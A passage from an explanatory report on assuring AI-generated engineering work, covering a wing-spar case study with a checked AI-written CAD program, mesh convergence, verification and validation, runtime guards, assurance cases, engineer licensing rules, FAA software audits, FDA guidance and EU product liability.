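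Suppose a gate releases 60% of calculation sheets. Engineers would have got 2% of those wrong, *f* is 0.5%, *g* is 1% and *h* is zero. The gain is 0.6 × (2% − 0.5% − 1%) = 0.3%, or 30 more correct sheets in every 10,000. If poor specifications raise *g* to 2%, the AI process produces 30 fewer correct sheets in every 10,000 than the engineers would have. A sound checker reduces *f* to zero but does not change *g*.

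Using engineers' overall error rate for *e* would make the AI look better than it is, because a gate tends to release the simple sheets, on which engineers rarely make mistakes. The formula assumes that engineers handle the rejected sheets as well as they would have without AI, which may not hold if they have already seen the AI's wrong answer. None of this applies to the spar, since there was only one.

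### The CAD program

Only the program that draws the spar had a deterministic check. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in about 40 seconds, in a fresh session without access to the checker's code, to a reference program that Tan had adopted, or to any later result. The checker ran the program, loaded the resulting file in a separate process and made 23 checks of the number of faces, the positions and sizes of the holes and stiffeners, the areas and the overall dimensions. Lengths had to be correct to within a thousandth of a millimetre.

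The program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, Claude would have had two more attempts, given only the list of failed conditions. If those had also failed, an engineer would have written the program, which would have had to pass the same checks.

Tan points out that one success shows almost nothing about how often Claude gets such programs right. Confidence in the geometry comes from the checker, which nobody has proved sound. Tan tested it on 32 cases, including 15 deliberately faulty versions of the reference program. One moved a hole by a millimetre, another put a stiffener on the wrong side, and a third moved a hole but still printed the correct overall dimensions. The checker rejected all 15. These are sensible faults to plant, but Tan chose them, so the result doesn't show how often the checker would miss faults that nobody thought of.

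The checks also can't show whether the specified shape suits its purpose, so Tan reviewed that separately. But if the checker covers the dimensions and the reviewer looks only at what the checker leaves out, any requirement missing from both lists goes unchecked.

Such gaps seem especially likely in physical design. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) warn that an AI system may ignore requirements that seem obvious to people but are hard to express. An AI-designed actuator bracket might be light and strong but leave no room for a spanner to reach the bolts. They also expect automation bias to affect engineers who review AI designs, although their paper discusses risks and reports no experiments.

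After the CAD program passed, conventional tools did all the calculations. The meshing program accepted only the geometry that had passed the checks, and the solver ran only after a separate program had checked all 21 of the solver's input files. Without these links between steps, someone could have checked one file and analysed another.

### Low stresses that did not pass

The solver used the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates approximate stresses in each. Smaller pieces should give a more accurate answer. Engineers therefore repeat the calculation with finer meshes and see whether the answer settles down, which they call mesh convergence. Tan used meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements and compared the last two:

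change = |fine − medium| / |fine|

Before the run, Tan set limits of 1% for displacement and buckling, and 5% for stress. The results below are for the largest upward load, with stress in megapascals (MPa).

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip displacement | 31.351 mm | 31.354 mm | 0.01% | 1% |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% |
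| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | 5% |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% |
| Flange stress | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% |

The calculated stress in the flange was 246.5 MPa, about half the 469 MPa it can carry before it yields, but the stress was still rising with each refinement and the results don't show where it would stop. If it grew by the same proportion with each further refinement, it would pass 469 MPa after three more. It might well level off long before that, but the criterion required a settled value and Tan didn't have one. All four stress criteria, covering two load levels in each direction, were therefore left to engineering judgement. Buckling passed because the factor had settled well above the required 1.5.

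Tan had expected some trouble of this kind. Calculated stresses often grow without limit at sharp corners and rigid connections, where real metal would give slightly. The rule therefore left out the 20 centimetres nearest the fixed end. But in the run, the highest remaining stress appeared at the other end, where a rigid connection applied the load, which the rule didn't exclude. The AI-written geometry was fine, but the stress rule that a person had approved was incomplete.

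After recording the verdicts, Tan looked at the flange without the last 20 centimetres at either end. The stress there rose only from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, so the problem seems to lie at the ends. Tan could have widened the excluded region and reported a pass, but kept the verdict and said that any better rule would have to be fixed before a new run. Changing the rule after seeing the results would have been like drawing new samples until one passed. A wider exclusion would not have solved everything anyway, because the stiffener stress remained unsettled when Tan left out the areas near the flanges.

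The study therefore doesn't establish whether the spar is strong enough, and Tan doesn't claim that it does. One person chose the criteria, reviewed the work and made the judgements, so the study lacked the independence that aviation requires for critical software. Tan didn't repeat the solver runs or compare the time taken with that of an ordinary analysis. The project used its own criteria rather than a certification authority's. The study does show that a team can write down in advance what would count as enough evidence, and then follow that rule even when the results already look good.

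### What an analysis needs besides a working solver

A settled answer can still be wrong about the real spar. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes standards on this, in which verification concerns whether the calculation is accurate and validation concerns whether its results agree with experiments. These meanings are narrower than the ones used for a whole product. ASME's *An Illustration of the Concepts of Verification and Validation* (2012) works through an example in roughly this order:

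1. **Check the program** against problems with known solutions. For example, a uniform beam fixed at one end bends by PL³/(3EI) at the other, where *P* is the load, *L* the length, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* a measure of the cross-section.
2. **Check the calculation**, mainly through mesh convergence.
3. **Compare its predictions with experiments**, allowing for uncertainty in both.
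4. **Decide whether the model is adequate** for its intended use.

Tan's study has good evidence for the first step, since the solver had passed its official tests and further examples of bending and buckling. It has mixed evidence for the second and reports no physical test for the third. The model's rigid connection at the tip was only an approximation for small rotations, so Tan had decided beforehand that a comparison with a more complete analysis would need human judgement whatever it showed. Tan kept this requirement even though the two analyses agreed within the 5% limit.

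To see what an experiment adds, suppose someone builds the spar and measures a tip displacement of 34.4 mm, when the model predicts 31.4 mm. A common way to combine independent uncertainties is:

u = √(u_calculation² + u_inputs² + u_measurement²)

If the material and thickness contribute 0.8 mm, the measurement 0.5 mm and the mesh almost nothing, then *u* is about 0.9 mm. The 3 mm difference is more than three times *u*, so the model is probably too stiff. Perhaps the real clamp gives a little while the modelled one is perfectly rigid, which refining the mesh would not have revealed.

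Agreement on one quantity doesn't validate a model for other quantities. ASME's *Verification and Validation in Computations* (2006) describes standards for solids, fluids and heat transfer that assess accuracy for specified variables at specified points. A model could predict the tip displacement accurately and still be wrong about the stress beside a hole.

An AI system can't satisfy these standards by completing a checklist. *An Overview of the ASME Guide*, written before the first version came out, says people commonly and wrongly expected the guide to be a definitive step-by-step procedure. The current edition, ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), provides a common language and general guidance. ASME wrote it with high-consequence predictions in mind and accepts less effort where the risk is lower, so someone has to decide how much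 checking each analysis needs.

### Fast approximations of a simulation

An AI surrogate is a learned model that imitates a simulation. Engineers train it on the results of perhaps a few thousand runs, and it then estimates the answer for a new design in a fraction of a second. This speed makes it possible to compare far more designs, but it adds another error:

total error ≤ surrogate error + calculation error + model error

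The surrogate error is the difference between the surrogate and the simulation. The calculation error is the difference between the simulation and an exact solution of its equations, and the model error is the difference between that solution and reality. If a surrogate predicts a stress of 300 MPa and the three errors are at most 15, 10 and 30 MPa, the real stress could be as high as 355 MPa.

A surrogate that closely matches a simulation also reproduces the simulation's errors. One trained on results from Tan's medium mesh might predict that mesh's flange stress of 182.6 MPa exactly, but this value is 26% below the fine-mesh result. Testing the surrogate against more medium-mesh runs would never reveal the discrepancy.

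Searching for the best design makes surrogate errors worse, because the search favours designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Suppose 1,000 designs all have the same true peak stress, and the surrogate's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5%. The lowest predicted stress will typically be about 16% below the true value. The surrogate's average error on randomly chosen designs does not reveal this bias.

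Engineers who use a surrogate model to choose a design can keep its error out of the evidence for that design by running the full simulation on it, with its own mesh study. The surrogate then affects only which design they chose. If the surrogate has to supply the final evidence, for instance because there are millions of load cases, the team needs a bound on its error over a declared range of designs and loads. A random sample of full simulations can estimate how often the surrogate exceeds a given error, but it can't rule out one large error in an unusual part of that range.

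### Guards and diverse backups

Some components remain hard to assure however much evidence a team collects. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) proposes trusting such components as little as possible and having the rest of the system compensate for them.

During design, this means accepting an AI-made plan, program or part if conventional tools that are themselves strongly assured verify it, much as in Tan's CAD check. This works only for designs that the tools can handle, and they can check less of a design the more original it is. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an aeroplane whose left and right sides differ, which an aerodynamic simulator might be unable to handle.

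During operation, a guard can step in when the weak component breaks a safety rule. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone nears the edge, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. If the AI alone would leave the airspace once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, the drone leaves the airspace about once in 10 million hours. This holds only if the guard is no more likely to fail in the situations where the AI fails than in others.

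The drone's guard has an advantage over many others because it doesn't need AI to locate the drone. In a landing system, for example, a learned model might find the runway in camera images. A guard that relies on the model's output can check that the approach is smooth and not too steep, but if the model mistakes a road for a runway, the guard will approve a smooth approach to the road. A guard that compares satellite position with the runway's surveyed location would catch that mistake, but it wouldn't detect a lorry parked on the runway.

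This difficulty is severe in self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" or "unknown", and never worked out her path. A guard using the same information would have had no path to check either.

Designers can give the guard simpler sensing that doesn't depend on AI, such as radar linked to emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this easier to assure but crude. Such a guard may brake for a cardboard box, and braking isn't the right response to every hazard. They cite tests in which existing automatic braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at junctions.

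Another option is a diverse backup, which does the same job with different sensors, software or training data. It may still fail on the same demands as the main system, as happened with separately written programs. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. A correlation of only 0.01 raises that rate to about one in a million. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone could demonstrate enough independence to justify the one-in-100-million figure.

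They still think diversity is useful as one layer among several. A nuclear plant has an operating control system, a second system that keeps the plant within safe limits, and a shutdown system. The safety argument depends on the shutdown system, while the second system keeps shutdowns rare. A car could similarly have a diverse AI safety system that changes lanes early, so that the assured emergency brake rarely has to act. The safety argument would depend on the brake, and the AI system would only have to make its interventions tolerable.

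A spar can't have a guard that intervenes in flight. Engineers can give the load a second path in case the spar cracks, and they can test a complete wing under load on the ground before anyone flies it. Like a guard, these measures protect against a mistaken analysis, whether a person or an AI system made it.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case explains why the evidence from checks, analyses, tests and guards, taken together, justifies using the spar. It divides a top claim, such as "this spar is strong enough", into smaller claims that evidence can support. Slides from the Software Certification Consortium (2025) suggest dividing the top claim by hazard, subsystem or environmental condition.

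Tan makes no claim about the analysis as a whole, but a short case using the study's results might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| The analysed geometry is the specified geometry | 23 checks, and tests of the checker | Supported |
| The solver works for this kind of problem | Official tests and known examples | Supported |
| The idealised spar will not buckle | Factors of 4.8 and 12.1, against a minimum of 1.5 | Supported |
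| Stresses stay below yield | Flange stress of 246.5 MPa, against 469 MPa | Challenged |
| The model represents the real spar | No physical test reported | Unsupported |

The counter-argument to the fourth claim is that the flange stress was still rising as the mesh got finer, so 246.5 MPa isn't a settled value. Engineers call a counter-argument like this a defeater. *SmartGSN* (2024), which describes a tool for managing assurance cases, quotes a broad definition of "defeater" that includes any gap in knowledge preventing complete confidence in the case.

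The team could answer the defeater by modelling the load connection as it will be in the real wing and repeating the analysis under a new rule. It could instead argue that the peak is an artefact of the rigid connection, but it would need evidence for that. Or it could narrow the claim to the part of the flange away from the ends and assess the ends separately, though it would still have to deal with the stiffener. More checks on the hole positions wouldn't help, because the top claim depends on every smaller claim, and strong evidence for one can't make up for a gap in another.

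Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could overturn it. A team can never be sure it has thought of every doubt, but under this standard reviewers can look for what would make each claim false, which is a better task than confirming that the claim has a document attached.

### Plausible cases written by AI

A language model can write a well-structured assurance case in minutes. For the spar, it might write that the flange stress is 47% below yield and cite the solver's results. The number and citation would be correct, but the sentence would mislead because it omits that the value hadn't settled. A reviewer who checked only the citation would find nothing wrong.

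In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) quote an FAA roadmap as saying that AI applications can generate the documents that support certification. The two NASA engineers investigated whether such proposals had any scientific basis.

AI's mistakes are one reason not to automate the writing of assurance cases, and another is that the difficulty of writing them may be useful. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) raises two possibilities. People might produce good cases despite the difficulty, in which case AI can remove it without loss, or they might produce good cases because of it. An engineer who tries to explain why a flange is safe, and can't, has learned something about the flange. If AI supplies a fluent explanation first, the engineer may never notice the difficulty. This matters more because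 Bloomfield and Rushby count the assurance case, along with hazard analysis and the validation of requirements, among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process.

One proposed remedy is to generate cases from approved templates. A template can ensure that a case for a spar includes a claim about mesh convergence, but not that the evidence for it is any good.

It seems safer to have AI look for flaws in an assurance case than to have it write the case. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses language models to suggest defeaters, or reasons the case might be wrong, for human analysts to judge. A bad suggestion wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas a bad argument in the case may persuade somebody to approve the part. But a short list of defeaters doesn't prove that the case is sound, because the model may have missed the same problem the analysts did.

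Engineers could write the claims and the main reasoning before they see any AI draft, then use AI to look for defeaters. Conventional software can handle the numbers. In Tan's study, a conventional program put the figures into the engineering report and checked them, while AI drafted the text for Tan to accept or revise. Comparing only the digits would not catch the misleading sentence about the flange, so the program should also copy each figure's status, putting "not converged" beside 246.5 MPa wherever it appears in the case.

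## Who can sign for the work, and what does an outside auditor examine?

A person, not an assurance case, has to approve a part, and for much engineering work the law limits who that person can be. In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who sign and seal plans for buildings, water systems and other works. If AI drafts plans faster than anyone can read them, a licensed engineer has to decide whether it is permissible to seal them without reading them in full.

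### Responsible charge

US licensing law generally allows engineers to seal only work for which they were in "responsible charge". The state boards belong to a national council, NCEES, whose *Model Rules* (2022) are a template that each board can adopt. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), quotes NCEES's model law, which defines the term as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. NSPE adds that the engineer must be active from conception to completion and make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them.

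NSPE also says that reviewing documents someone else has prepared, without taking part in the design, doesn't count. So reading every page isn't enough. It may not be necessary either, because the definition lets other people make decisions under the engineer's direction. The engineer in charge of a bridge doesn't recheck every bolt. But someone on the team worked out each bolt and understood it, which may not be true of an AI-generated design.

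States word the rule on responsible charge differently. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists activities that demonstrate it, including choosing the method of work, establishing quality controls, reviewing designs and correcting errors. An engineer who sets up automatic checks for AI output is clearly doing some of these things, but would have trouble claiming to have reviewed designs that nobody opened.

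North Carolina's rule is harder to satisfy. An engineer in responsible charge must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2024). Training slides from the state's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026) add that the engineer must examine and direct the work throughout its development and be able to answer questions about engineering decisions. Under the board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), approved on 16 July 2025, the engineer remains fully responsible however much AI contributed. The guidelines also require records of calculations, drawings, inputs and outputs that demonstrate responsible charge.

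Suppose an engineer in North Carolina wants to seal 10,000 AI-written calculation sheets for a building's steel connections after checking 299 and finding no defects. The sample is useful evidence about the batch, but if the board asks why sheet 7,412 leaves out wind load, the engineer will have to open that sheet for the first time to answer. That seems to fall short of full professional knowledge. The engineer would have a better case if all the sheets used one method that the engineer had chosen and understood, and a checker had confirmed every load case. None of these rules directly addresses that arrangement, so the engineer would be wise to ask the board before sealing the sheets.

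### Case 24-2

In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the society's Board of Ethical Review applies these ideas to the case of an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", who used unfamiliar AI software to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts had retired.

Engineer A reviewed the report thoroughly, checking key facts against journal articles and searching for copied wording, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments for the site. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

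The board reached three conclusions:

- **The report** was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked it properly, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations.
- **The plans** were unethical because Engineer A had not maintained responsible charge. Using AI to draft them was acceptable in itself.
- **Disclosure** of AI use to the client was not obligatory unless the contract required it, though the board recommended considering it when AI plays a significant part.

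The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's statement, in its discussion, that AI had shaped the work enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit. An engineer who reads only the conclusions would miss that statement.

On the plans, the board compared AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it. AI-generated work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work. In an earlier case, 90-6, the board had similarly allowed engineers to seal documents prepared on a computer-aided drafting system under their direction and control.

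The intern comparison works well for a few drawings but less well for thousands of sheets, because no engineer could question an intern about every one. The board expects the engineer to understand the output, so its reasoning counts against sealing work that nobody has read. But Engineer A had no substitute for reading, such as a sound checker, so the board didn't have to decide whether one would be enough. It also didn't address legal questions, and its opinions are ethical guidance for the profession, so a state board could reach a different answer.

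### What a signature adds

A signature shows that someone with the authority to approve the work did so, and it identifies who must answer for it. Under Minnesota's rules, the signer is the person whose skill and judgement the document embodies and who takes responsibility for its accuracy and adequacy. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility in its definition of responsible charge. This responsibility gives the signer a strong reason to check the work because an engineer, unlike an AI system, can lose a licence.

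A signature lets a later investigator identify whom to ask about the work, as the recorded human decisions do in the wing-spar study. It does not show that the work is correct. A second signature from Engineer A would not have added the missing safety features to the plans. How strongly a signature supports the quality of the work depends on what the signer did before signing.

Many engineers who design aircraft don't need a state licence, because many states exempt manufacturers' employees, but aviation has its own form of sign-off. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a designee (someone authorised to act for the FAA) can approve a version of software for official testing by signing a statement of compliance. That signature, too, means little unless someone has examined the evidence first.

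### How the FAA reviews software without reading it all

Outside auditors have never read everything they audit. *Study on Technical Focuses and Sampling Coverage Strategy of Airborne Software Reviews* (Sun, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 14 million lines of code for the Boeing 787. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 46,700 hours, or some 23 years of work, to read it all once.

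The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011) describes four reviews, spread over a project so that reviewers find problems while the developer can still fix them cheaply. A project may combine some of the reviews or add more.

| Review | When it happens | What the auditors ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer has finished and checked its plans | Plans for development, verification, change control, quality assurance and certification; coding standards; any tool qualification plans |
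| Development | Typically at least half of the requirements, design and code is complete and reviewed | Requirements, design, source code, review results, problem reports |
| Verification | Typically at least half of the verification and test data is complete and reviewed | Test cases, results, compiled code, any tool qualification data |
| Final | The final version is built and verified | Final results, problem reports, the exact configuration, a summary of the work |

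The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) deleted part of this chapter to allow more flexibility. The 2018 version replaced the whole order and leaves the number and scope of reviews to be decided for each project. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the four stages as common practice for authorities in the United States, Europe, Australia and China.

Under the 2011 procedure, the FAA team prepares for an on-site review by reading the plans and asking the developer's managers, programmers and testers to be available for questions. The team then reviews a sample of the project data, which the FAA calls the primary means of assessing compliance. The FAA defines sampling as choosing a representative set of the data to judge whether all the data so far comply. The definition includes no sample size.

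Sun and colleagues recommend choosing samples by risk and following them in both directions. For the altitude-hold software, an auditor might trace the requirement about a single faulty source down to its test results, or start from a line of code and look for the requirement behind it. Samples chosen this way aren't random, so they can't support a statistical claim about the rest of the code.

A "finding" in the 2011 procedure is a failure to show compliance with an objective, so correct code can produce a finding if the evidence for it is missing. An "observation" is a possible improvement that the developer may ignore. The auditors record which items they examined and how they reached each finding, so that someone can reconstruct the finding later.

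Sun and colleagues advise authorities to consider more frequent reviews, including several development and verification reviews, if a project has multiple problems in testing. Later reviews also follow up earlier findings, and auditors go back to development data after major changes. A developer with a poor first review can therefore expect auditors to sample more of its work, but no formula sets how much more, so this is a matter of judgement.

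The FAA also adjusts its involvement before it finds anything. The 2011 procedure scores a project on 25 criteria for up to 212 points, and a lower score means closer oversight. Suppose a Level A project would score 140, which calls for medium involvement. If AI generation makes its technology highly novel and its methods largely non-standard, the score could fall by up to 16 points, to 124, which calls for high involvement. Under the same procedure, Level A and B projects typically get high involvement whatever their score if new technology or unusual tools raise policy questions. The 2017 revision removed the chapter containing this scheme but kept its worksheets, and the 2018 order offers worksheets only as examples.

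### What changes when AI wrote the code

The development review normally starts after the developer has reviewed the source code, so the auditor's sample checks that earlier review. If a generator wrote the code and no one at the company read it, the auditor may be the first person to see the sampled lines, and no one will have read the rest. The sample would then have to support much more than it was designed to.

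The FAA spaced its reviews for projects that take months or years, but a generator could write the second half of the code in the week after the development review, perhaps using a newer model. The authority could deal with this by tying its approval to particular versions of the generator and the code, and by reviewing again after a material change.

An auditor would also need more access than usual:

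- **Generation records.** These let the auditor trace a problem to its source. If one routine confuses feet with metres because of a faulty standing instruction, the auditor can ask for every routine that used the same instruction. This is a better way to widen the investigation than drawing another 50 files at random.
- **The right to rerun checks.** The auditor should be able to run the tests, proof checkers and analysis tools on the locked files, on a machine that the generator can't reach. Rerunning the generator is less useful, because a fresh answer says little about the one that went into the product.
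- **Planted defects.** The auditor should choose them and keep them secret from the reviewers. If reviewers catch 12 of 40, the company's stack of signed review forms is much weaker evidence than it looks.

An auditor who plants faults in safety software should use a separate copy and confirm that none of the faults reaches the released version. The faults should also resemble real ones, including missing requirements.

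It is still useful to interview the responsible engineer. If the engineer can explain a sampled line only by asking the generator, the approval probably wasn't based on much understanding. The FAA documents above don't prescribe these additions, so until an authority does, a developer would have to agree to them in its plans or contracts.

### The FDA's approach to factory software

Auditing everything this closely would be wasteful. In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, that recommends scaling the effort to the risk. It covers software that medical-device makers use to run their production or quality systems. It doesn't cover software that is a medical device or part of one, so a company can't use it to justify light testing of AI-written code in a pacemaker.

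The manufacturer first states what each function of the software is for, then asks whether its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably makes the device less safe. The FDA calls this a high process risk. A program that controls the temperature at which a machine seals sterile packaging would probably pose a high process risk, while one that only plots past temperatures for a monthly report probably wouldn't.

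The manufacturer might write out test steps and expected results in advance for the sealing program, and have an experienced user try to make the plotting program fail without following a script. For both programs, it keeps a record of the intended use, the risk, the testing, any problems and the conclusion. The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the regulations.

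The same reasoning applies to AI-written factory tools, because the risk depends on what a failure would do, whoever wrote the code. But if someone later connects the plotting program to the sealing machine's controls, the old record no longer justifies using it.

### Product liability in the European Union

When a product injures someone, a court may have to decide whether it was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

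The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a device or through the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It also covers digital manufacturing files, which contain the information a machine needs to make an object automatically. An AI-written file that drives a milling machine could therefore itself be a product. A stress report probably couldn't, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product, but the bracket that relied on the report would be.

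Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Suppose an AI system wrote the control software for a home boiler, nobody read all of it, and the boiler overheated and burned someone. The manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that a qualified engineer had signed for the software, or that the company had followed a respectable process.

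A court can still order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. For the boiler, this might include the test results and the generation records. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage.

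Another presumption seems especially relevant to AI-generated work. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, but a company that can't explain its own boiler software would have trouble producing it.

The directive gives manufacturers a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states can limit this defence. The test is objective, so it depends on what anyone could have known at the time. If a competent reader would have found the fault, the boiler maker could not defend itself by showing that it had more code than its staff could read.
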